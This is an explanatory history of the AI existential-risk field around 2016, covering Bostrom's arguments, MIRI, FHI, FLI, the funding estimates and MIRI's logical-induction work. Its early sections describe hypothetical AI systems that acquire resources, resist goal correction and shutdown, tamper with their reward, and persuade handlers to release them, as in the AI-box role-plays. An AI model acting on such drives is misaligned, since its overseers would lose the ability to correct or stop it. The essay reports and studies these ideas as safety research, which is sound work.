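# Who was working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI around 2016, and what they did

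## What was the worry, and who had worked on it before 2016?

Around 2016 a few dozen people worked on the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford had existed for a decade or more. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge dated from 2012, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston and AI Impacts, a small forecasting project, dated from 2014. Other people worked in university computer science departments, inside AI companies or on their own.

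### The vocabulary

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), applied the term "existential risk" to any event that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition includes catastrophes that people survive but that end all prospect of a good future. It excludes a world war from which civilisation recovers.

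People in the field used "advanced AI" to mean a system able to do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, didn't meet this definition because it could only play chess. Nor did the scientific community, because it is too loosely connected to be a single intellect that someone could hold a conversation with.

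Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2016 many people said "AI control" or "the value alignment problem" instead.

Machine learning means building systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. For example, a program learning a video game, with the score as its reward, tries moves more or less at random and shifts towards those that raised the score. The designers choose the reward but don't specify the behaviour, so a badly chosen reward can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

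### The argument

The standard illustration comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, retold it in a 2015 review. In that version, an AI system manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It is capable enough to pursue this goal to the limit, so it converts first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclips. The example is a simplified illustration of a more general argument, and nobody offered it as a forecast.

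A system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences and scoring those consequences against a goal has a reason to gather energy, money, computing power and raw material, whatever its designers intended, because these resources help achieve nearly any goal. It also has a reason to keep running, since it can't pursue its goal once someone switches it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these tendencies in 2008 and called them drives. Bostrom later called the pattern "instrumental convergence" (Burden 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

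By the same reasoning, a system would resist correction. If engineers replace goal X with goal Y, less of X will come about. A system that judges every option by how much X results will therefore rate the replacement badly and act to prevent it. Bostrom meant this partly as reassurance, because a system that started with a friendly goal would also keep it. But if the first attempt at the goal were slightly wrong, it would be very hard to fix.

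Bostrom argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a very intelligent system would not necessarily reject paperclips as a silly thing to want. Open Philanthropy added that a machine may understand what people wanted and still pursue the flawed goal they gave it, so the danger does not depend on the machine misunderstanding them.

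Easy fixes tend to fail. Burden gives the example of designers who ask for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. The system can never completely rule out a miscount, so it counts again, and then builds more equipment to count with, because each recount slightly raises the probability that the job is done.

All of this is dangerous only if people can't overrule the machine. Bostrom thought they might not be able to, since the first superintelligence could be unrivalled, and even one confined to an isolated computer with a text link might persuade its handlers to let it out. The experimental support he cited for that last claim was two role-plays between people, which prove little about machines. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, twice played a confined AI against a human gatekeeper, and both gatekeepers released him.

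Open Philanthropy's reviewers considered the whole argument highly speculative but plausible. They used an analogy with evolution. Little time separates humans from their hominid ancestors, which suggests that the gain in intelligence was small on some absolute scale, yet it gave humans power over the welfare of most other species, even without malice. They also compared AI with bridges. Engineers can vouch for a bridge because they understand its properties well and it faces a limited range of circumstances, but nobody knew how to vouch for a system that learns quickly and acts in open-ended settings.

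The same reviewers listed ways in which the argument could fail:

- Loss of control seems to require very broad competence. Narrower AI, say a program that reads papers and proposes experiments, might transform the world first and change the problem beyond recognition.
- It also seems to require an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions by their expected consequences. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had argued that powerful tools without this structure could plausibly come earlier.
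- A system might cheat itself, for instance by setting its own reward to the maximum, and leave the world alone.
- Progress from subhuman to superhuman ability might be slow. Chess programs took decades to climb from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

The point about agency is the most serious, because the argument for Omohundro's drives applies only to a system that ranks its options against a stable goal. Burden observes that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously work this way. In 2015 it was an open question whether advanced machines would, and no experiment of the time could settle it.

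Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, complained that many public critics attacked stories about conscious machines with hostile emotions, when the worrying case was a machine faithfully pursuing a badly specified objective. Open Philanthropy agreed with him. Researchers had no consensus on when advanced AI would arrive, though in a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom many gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would do most human professions as well as a typical person.

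### From the Singularity Institute to *Superintelligence*

The idea is much older than the institutes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design still better ones. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. For decades, some people repeated this condition but hardly anyone studied it.

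Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, and at first they meant to build an advanced AI themselves. The institute's mission in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. Over the next few years he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute gradually shifted from trying to bring about advanced AI to worrying about its safety. Burden finds no clear date for the change.

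For most of its first twelve years the institute promoted ideas as much as it did research. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's essays on rational thinking drew readers to the blog Overcoming Bias and its successor, LessWrong. It then gave up most of this work, selling the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012 and handing its rationality teaching to the Center for Applied Rationality. On 30 January 2013 MIRI (2013) announced its present name and "a singular focus on research". It changed its name partly because the Summit's buyer wanted to avoid confusion between two organisations with "Singularity" in their names, and partly because researchers it consulted had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name. Its research leaned towards mathematics and formal logic.

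FHI had an easier start. In 2005 the philanthropist James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small portion of it was the institute's first money, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom became director, though AI was not yet the main subject. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the early institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and a large European grant to study the ethics of human enhancement, and that it did some work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

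The turn to AI was partly accidental. In 2009, Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general, but its chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. People at an FHI conference in January 2011 received an early manuscript. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the conference. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom's book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

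Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was already in print, including orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the paperclip thought experiment. Bostrom's contribution was to assemble this material into one long argument that the step from human-level AI to something far more intelligent might be very quick, that it might leave a single powerful agent with objectives at odds with human interests, and that this could end in extinction. The book became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Open Philanthropy recommended it as the most detailed statement of the risk, without endorsing all its arguments.

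People involved with the older institutes helped start the newer ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up CSER and became its first executive director. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI, co-founded both CSER and FLI.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI brought this small circle together with leading AI researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody's remarks would be made public without permission. About eighty people appear in the group photograph. Existential risk had a modest place in the programme, which is printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). After a morning of overviews, there were four main sessions, on jobs, on when human-level AI might arrive, on law and ethics, and on "Intelligence explosion: science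 or fiction?". Bostrom and Musk spoke at the last session, and Yudkowsky shared a panel there with Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders.

FLI published an open letter on 11 January. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000. Signatories eventually included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in neural networks. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, also signed. He had written in *Our Final Century* that believers in a coming technological "singularity" were at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe.

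The Future of Life Institute's short open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research on making increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It did not call for laws, a pause or limits on AI, and it did not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". An attached 2015 document of the same title gave examples of suitable research. Loss of control over advanced AI was one of many topics it covered, alongside economics, law and autonomous weapons.

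FLI's later call for grant proposals, which Musk funded with a $10 million gift, divided technical research into four areas. Verification concerns whether a system can be proved to have the formal properties its builders specified. Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification might still behave badly, as in the paperclip problem. Security concerns manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns how people keep meaningful authority over a system once it is running.

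The list was so broad that a signature could mean several things, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged. Its reviewers did not know how many signatories thought loss of control was worth researching. If most did, the reviewers saw that as a reason to take the risk more seriously. They would also be concerned if most did not, because that would mean eminent people had signed without engaging with the question, and would imply that those best placed to examine the risk were not examining it. This second argument is weaker, because a researcher could have considered loss of control, judged it remote, and signed because of the other items on the list. So although the letter is good evidence that safety had become a respectable topic for AI researchers, it doesn't reliably show what they believed about extinction.

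### Why the subject became topical

The worry became respectable partly because of events in AI itself. Neural networks, a decades-old technique loosely modelled on the brain, began to work far better from 2012, because hardware had become fast enough to train large ones. Burden reproduces an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years until 2010, and then every 5.7 months until around 2015. Programs came to recognise images with high accuracy and to play most of a set of Atari video games at human level. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.

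The Go match had limited bearing on the argument, because AlphaGo could only play Go and its designers could state its goal, winning, exactly. But it had become so strong partly through reinforcement learning, in which designers supply a reward and the machine learns for itself how to obtain it. Anyone who had read Bostrom could ask what would happen when the reward was harder to specify.

People who took up that question did four kinds of work, and many did more than one:

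- **Technical safety research** was mathematics, computer science and experiments aimed at making AI systems behave as intended.
- **AI strategy**, which most people now call AI governance, was research on how states, companies and researchers should handle the arrival of advanced AI.
- **Field-building** meant recruiting, training and convening people so that a research field could grow. Sandberg's account of it begins with convincing other practitioners that the topic deserves study at all.
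- **Funding** had come mainly from a few rich individuals, Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel among them. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* has Thiel's last donation in the area falling in 2015; the next year Open Philanthropy made AI safety one of its focus areas.

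## How many people and how much money were involved in 2016?

Organisations working explicitly on existential risk from AI spent about $6.6 million in 2016, enough to pay for a few dozen people working full time. This is Seb Farquhar's estimate from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017), published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. FLI, whose grants are a large part of the total, paid for his research. Later work, such as *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, starts from Farquhar's figures.

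### Farquhar's estimate

Farquhar put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. He divided it as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Kind of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Technical research at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
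| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** |

In 2014, MIRI and FHI did almost all the work. MIRI and company researchers accounted for most of the growth in 2015, and in 2016 universities joined them through FLI's grants. Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which he called a very loose guess, but his detailed figures add up to $9.09 million. Most of the gap is $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which he included in his charts but not in his table.

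He counted a project if the people running it called it AI safety work, or if people in the field described it to him that way. If an organisation worked on AI only part of the time, he estimated the proportion from its list of projects and counted that share of its budget. Companies did not publish their spending on safety, so he asked some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time went into it. He assumed that a full-time company researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing.

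Farquhar tried to count money when people spent it, which often happens long after a funder announces a grant. FLI awarded its grants in 2015, but money can take months to get through a university's administration. He assumed that the grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later.

His estimate leaves out computer scientists who worked on verification, transparency or control for other reasons, and everyone working on near-term AI policy. But it includes all of FLI's grantees, and one of their papers from 2016 is about algorithms that learn from people's records without exposing private data. The same paper written on an ordinary government grant would not have counted. So the estimate measures the community that saw itself as working on AI safety, and is a poor measure of how much relevant research existed.

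Farquhar also gave headcounts for the end of 2016 in full-time equivalents (FTE), which count part-time work as fractions of a full-time job. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind was probably second with three to four FTE, most of whom had joined just before the year ended. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI group, probably had 0.5 to 1.5. He based these figures on anecdotes about hiring, without confirmation from DeepMind. It is unclear from his wording whether the last range is for each group or both together, but either way the four groups had between ten and fourteen technical safety researchers in total.

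### What the main institutes spent

Spending figures exist for three of the older organisations. The third, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), was a very small American group run by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett.

| Organisation | Spending in 2015 | Spending in 2016 | Share of Farquhar's 2016 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.65 million | $1.75 million | 27% |
| FHI | no figure | £1.1 million (about $1.38 million) | at most 21% |
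| GCRI | $98,000 | about $170,000 | at most 3% |

Farquhar meant to count only work on AI, but FHI and GCRI also studied other catastrophes, so their shares are upper limits. MIRI, which worked only on AI, accounted for 27% of all spending in 2016, down from about half in 2014 and 2015, although its budget had grown. Its share of spending on technical research was 38% that year.

### How far to trust the estimate

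Open Philanthropy's 2015 review listed $1,237,557 of revenue for MIRI in 2014 and an annual budget of about $1 million for FHI in 2013. Together that is about $2.24 million, roughly half a million more than Farquhar's total of $1.75 million for 2014. Differences in what the figures measure could explain the whole gap. MIRI may have saved some of its revenue, and the FHI figure is for a different year and covers all the institute's subjects.

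FLI's own accounts are a better test. FLI awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, so Farquhar's 37% comes to about $2.6 million for 2016. *Making a Difference*, FLI's annual report for that year, says that FLI spent $2.6 million in total and that 84% of this went to AI research projects. That is about $2.2 million, or 31% of the sum awarded. Farquhar's estimate is roughly $450,000 higher, a difference equal to 7% of his figure for the whole field. (FLI's total spending equals 37% of the awards, so Farquhar may have used the wrong total, or this may be a coincidence.) This check isn't exact either, because universities spend money some time after FLI pays it out, and they may also have had some left from 2015.

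The figure for companies is probably too high as well. At $300,000 each, $1.6 million pays for a little over five researchers for a full year. The companies had about that many in December, after most of DeepMind's group had arrived. Unless Farquhar included people at companies he didn't name, he seems to have counted a full year's cost for some researchers who started partway through the year.

Farquhar also wrote that budgets for AI strategy grew by about 20% in 2016, but in his table they rise from $0.93 million to $1.50 million, an increase of 61%. He concluded that money for non-technical work had not kept up with the field. The table supports a weaker version of this conclusion, because technical spending doubled in the same year.

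Allowing for these errors, the true total for 2016 may have been nearer $6 million, still more than three times the 2014 figure. Spending probably grew more than the work did, though. Several researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar's method assigns a person a higher cost after such a move even if their research stays the same. He thought the increase could be tenfold for someone who had been living on very little. It would be much smaller for someone leaving MIRI, which spent $250,000 per research fellow, including managers, rent and events.

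### Fifty organisations and a few dozen people

Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016. Most were tiny, so this is compatible with a total of only a few dozen full-time jobs. FLI's 37 teams make up much of that count, and a typical team was a professor who also taught and did other research, perhaps with a student or two. If thirty university groups shared the $1.22 million that Farquhar assigned to universities, they had about $40,000 each that year, less than the cost of one full-time researcher. Other groups, such as a team at Yale studying the global politics of AI, paid low salaries or none.

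No complete headcount exists for 2016, but a rough one can be estimated from the money involved. If every researcher cost as much as one at MIRI, $6.56 million would support 26 of them, or 52 if the average cost was half that. Many more people worked on the subject for a few hours a week.

Counts with looser criteria are much larger. *AI Watch*, Issa Rice's online database of people and organisations connected with AI safety, lists 359 positions that began in 2015 and 627 that began in 2016. One person can hold several positions. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was at OpenAI by the end of 2016, appears under ten organisations over the years, and Bostrom and Russell appear under seven each. The database also includes hundreds of OpenAI employees, whatever their job. Rice warns that an entry doesn't mean the position makes AI safer. About two-thirds of the entries have no end date,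 so the database can't be used to count how many people were active in a given year.

### Who paid

Musk's $10 million gift to FLI was the main source of new money in 2016. In a later review of the grants programme, Open Philanthropy (2017) reported contributing $1,186,000, so Musk paid for most of the $7.1 million that FLI awarded. If grantees spent about $2.2 million in 2016, the programme funded a third of the field's spending, including some of MIRI's and FHI's.

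Open Philanthropy was about to become a larger funder than Musk. Its money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for the year. He judged causes by how much was at stake, how few others were working on them, and whether a funder could do anything useful.

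On the first criterion, he thought there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worried that people would misuse such systems and that the systems would cause catastrophic accidents by pursuing badly specified goals. He did not think an accident of that size was likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes were so high that even a small chance justified a lot of effort.

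He found the field badly neglected. Its few organisations were mostly connected to effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream machine learning. He knew of no private funder besides Musk operating on a similar scale.

His main doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early. He had expected AI methods to change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because transformative AI now seemed possible within 20 years, and partly because researchers had described problems they could start on immediately, such as how to build a learning system that won't tamper with its reward signal. He also thought that even if the first results proved useless, the work would train people who might be needed later.

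Karnofsky's staff tested these views on AI researchers they did not already know well, and looked for sceptics in particular. They asked for 35 conversations and had 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, perhaps partly because a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had not thought much about the subject, so their general approval is weak evidence about the risk itself.

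By the end of the year, as Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, reported, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $11 million in AI grants. The largest were:

- $5.56 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's new centre at Berkeley
- $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms
- about $2 million to FHI
- $500,000 to MIRI.

AI Impacts received one of the smaller grants, $32,000 in December, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts*. The $11 million in grants is far more than Farquhar's figure of $6.56 million for the whole field's spending that year, because many of the grants were meant to last several years and the recipients had barely started to use them. It was a modest sum for Open Philanthropy, which recommended more than $100 million of grants in 2016, including about $20 million for criminal justice reform and $15 million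 for farm animal welfare. AI took more of its senior staff's time, which Karnofsky considered scarcer than money.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a much larger grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy justified the grant by this partnership, which it said would give it some influence over how OpenAI handled safety. It argued that if transformative AI came early, a company building the technology could matter far more than organisations that only studied the risks. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so counting the grant as safety spending would be a mistake.

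Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which matches the figures above. He suggested that if the money meant little to OpenAI, what it really gained was a respected safety funder's endorsement. On that view, the partnership could change OpenAI's reputation even if it didn't change its behaviour.

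Other donors were less prominent in 2016. FLI thanked Tallinn, MIRI's long-standing donor, in its report but did not say how much he gave. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded £10 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, a grant that CSER had helped to secure. The centre studied AI's effects in general, so only part of that money counts as funding for work on existential risk. Small donors gave little by comparison. FLI received 143 donations in 2016, and only eight of its donors gave $5,000 or more.

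### Relying on a few donors

There were so few large donors that whole parts of the field depended on a single funding decision. Most of the money for technical research at universities came through FLI, and Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when those grants and some of FHI's money would run out together. By May 2016, Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI. FLI later announced a second round of grants, which it said his donation had made possible, but researchers deciding whether to train students in the subject could not have known in advance that more grants would come.

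The funders and the people they funded were also personally close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniel Dewey, who worked full time on its AI grants, had worked at FHI and FLI and been a research associate at MIRI. Karnofsky saw such connections as an advantage because they let him consult the people who had thought hardest about the problem, but he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. Disclosing the connections let outsiders take them into account, but it was no substitute for a second large funder with different advisers, who might have reached different conclusions.

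MIRI was the organisation most dependent on one funder's opinion. Despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, less than a tenth of what it gave Russell's centre. MIRI also missed a fundraising target that year. In 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*). That is $1.25 million a year, or about 70% of what MIRI spent in 2016. When Open Philanthropy explained its OpenAI grant, it wrote that it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's income, and that it was less comfortable about this with its other AI grantees than with OpenAI.

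## What was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doing?

MIRI spent most of 2016 on mathematics. Nate Soares ran the institute from Berkeley as executive director, Yudkowsky was a senior researcher, and most of their colleagues were new. According to MIRI's review of 2015, the research team at the start of that year was Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined between March and December 2015, while Soares gave up full-time research to manage the institute.

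The team divided its time between two research programmes. Agent foundations, which dated from 2014, concerned the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making. A newer programme, which began in May 2016, concerned systems built with machine learning.

### Why mathematics

MIRI's researchers asked how anyone could get the right outcome even in principle, given unlimited computing power or extremely powerful learning systems, as MIRI (2016) explained in a public question session that October. Most AI researchers instead ask how to build a practical system that does something useful. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) described the method as trying to design an aligned system for a computer the size of Jupiter and noting every step that nobody knows how to take. If a problem remains even with unlimited computing power, faster hardware won't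 solve it, and the theory is missing something.

Soares used logic because it was the best tool mathematicians had for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because he expected advanced AI to work by proving theorems. He expected any advanced system to reason about questions it lacked the time to settle, and he doubted that people could make such reasoning reliable without understanding how it worked.

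The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which Soares and Fallenstein drafted in 2014, favoured problems that were tractable, uncrowded and focused, and that people could not leave for early AI systems to solve. The main ones were:

- **Realistic world-models.** Standard theories of reinforcement learning draw a sharp line between an agent and its environment, but a real computer is part of the world it learns about. How should it reason about a world that contains it?
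- **Decision theory.** A program that follows fixed rules will in fact take one particular action. What does it mean for it to ask what would happen if it took another?
- **Logical uncertainty.** How probable is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted?
- **Vingean reflection.** How can a system have good grounds for trusting a more intelligent successor, when it can't predict the successor's reasoning in detail?

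MIRI called work on these four problems "highly reliable agent design". The agenda also covered error tolerance, which includes corrigibility (a system's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off), and value specification (how to state the right goal).

Researchers had no system to test, so they had to rely on judgement to decide which gaps in the theory mattered. Soares admitted that they chose largely by mathematical intuition, and that such intuitions were very hard to explain to outsiders.

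### Logical induction

MIRI's main result of the year was a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses a defect in ordinary probability theory. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from any other truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. But the laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit, even without having computed it. I. J. Good, who later predicted the intelligence explosion, had pointed out this problem by 1950.

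The paper's solution is an imaginary stock market. Each statement in some formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

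The traders are computer programs that receive the history of prices each day, including that day's, and place orders to buy and sell. One simple trader compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not the case that..."). The two statements are equivalent, so the trader makes a risk-free profit whenever the prices differ by buying the cheaper one and selling the other.

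A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. These gains and losses are the values of its holdings under every assignment of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Any sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

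The criterion weakens a much older standard from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who defended the laws of probability by arguing that a bookmaker could extract guaranteed profits from anyone who broke them. No reasoner can meet that standard in mathematics, because the bookmaker only needs to know one theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues required only that no bookmaker with limited computing time could make unlimited profits.

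One difficulty is a statement that refers to its own price, such as "this statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". Everyone should buy it at 40 cents, because it is then true, but sell it at 60, because it is then false. The paper avoids the paradox by requiring that each trader's orders change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between. In a logical inductor, the prices of a series of such statements end up extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient method can tell which side of 50 each one is on.

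The same requirement makes it possible to construct a logical inductor. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm merges a growing list of traders into one combined trader, and each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain. Every efficient trader eventually joins the list, so none can exploit the market forever.

### A distant digit of pi

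An example with digits of pi shows how the criterion produces sensible probabilities. For day n, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, used the statement "the digit at position Ackermann(n, n) is a 7". Ackermann is a function that grows so fast that its value for n = 4 is already too long to write out. The digit has to be very distant because a trader on day n has time to compute the nth digit.

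Suppose the market keeps pricing these statements at 15 cents. A trader could sell one share of each, taking in $150 after 1,000 sales. If the digits behave like random ones, about 100 of them will be 7s, so the trader will pay out about $100 and keep about $50. It can limit its risk by keeping only a few bets open and waiting for deduction to settle them before placing more. It can repeat this indefinitely, so its profits have no limit, which the criterion forbids. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy 1,000 shares for $50 and collect about $100. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient program can find a pattern in the digits.

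The probability a person assigns to a digit should change as they think more, if thinking can settle what the digit is. Critch's slides for *Logical Induction* use the example of the tenth digit of the square root of 10. The probability that it is a 7 might be 10% after a minute's thought, 1% after a day and zero in the limit, since the digit is not a 7. The probability of rolling a 7 on a ten-sided die stays at 10% however long anyone thinks.

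Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a theory of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. For example:

- In the limit, the prices are logically consistent. Every provable statement approaches $1 and every refutable one approaches zero.
- The prices reflect patterns before proofs arrive. If a brilliant mathematician's conjectures keep turning out to be true, the inductor comes to price new ones highly long before anyone can prove them.
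- Among statements priced at about 30 cents, about 30% turn out to be true, if the proportion settles down at all.
- The inductor assigns accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and it gives its future probabilities more weight than its present ones.

The best evidence that this one condition captures something basic about reasoning is how much follows from it. The algorithm is still useless in practice, because it has to simulate an ever-growing list of trading programs and find prices that defeat all of them together. It also can't direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. The guarantees concern the long run, and the paper gives poor bounds on how soon they take effect. In the pi example, a cautious trader might wait unimaginably long for its first bet to settle, and until then the price could be badly wrong.

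MIRI presented the result as a theoretical standard and hoped it would help with alignment later. Its announcement gave the example of an AI system that learns what people want by watching them. If a person makes a losing move at chess, the system shouldn't conclude that the person wanted to lose. It needs a model of people who don't see all the consequences of what they know, and standard probability theory doesn't supply one. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the work the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

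### Two programs that read each other's code

A smaller result concerned cooperation between programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the textbook prediction is that both defect.

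Now suppose that the players are programs that can read each other's code. Critch's example, FairBot, searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though neither seems able to finish its proof until the other has, which suggests that both would run out of time and defect. Critch wrote that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists asked what the two copies would do, and that all of them gave the wrong answer at first.

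Both cooperate if k is large enough, because of Löb's theorem. Löb proved in the 1950s that if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot's code guarantees that if there is a short enough proof of p, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes p true. This meets the theorem's condition, so a proof of p exists, and both programs find it.

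The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but real programs have to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version with a limit. He also showed that the programs don't have to be identical to cooperate. An earlier design cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy's code was enough to make them defect. Critch's result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find a suitable proof that the other will, even if they are written in different languages.

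Löb's theorem is also the main obstacle in Vingean reflection. An AI system deciding whether to install a new version of itself would need to establish that whatever the new version proves is true. If the two versions use the same proof system, the theorem prevents this. A system that could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true" could prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on ways around this obstacle inside an existing proof-checking program.

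### The machine-learning programme

In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch would spend most of their time for at least a year on alignment for machine-learning systems. They would assume that advanced AI might arrive fairly soon and resemble existing learning systems, whereas researchers working on agent foundations made no assumption about when or how advanced AI would arrive.

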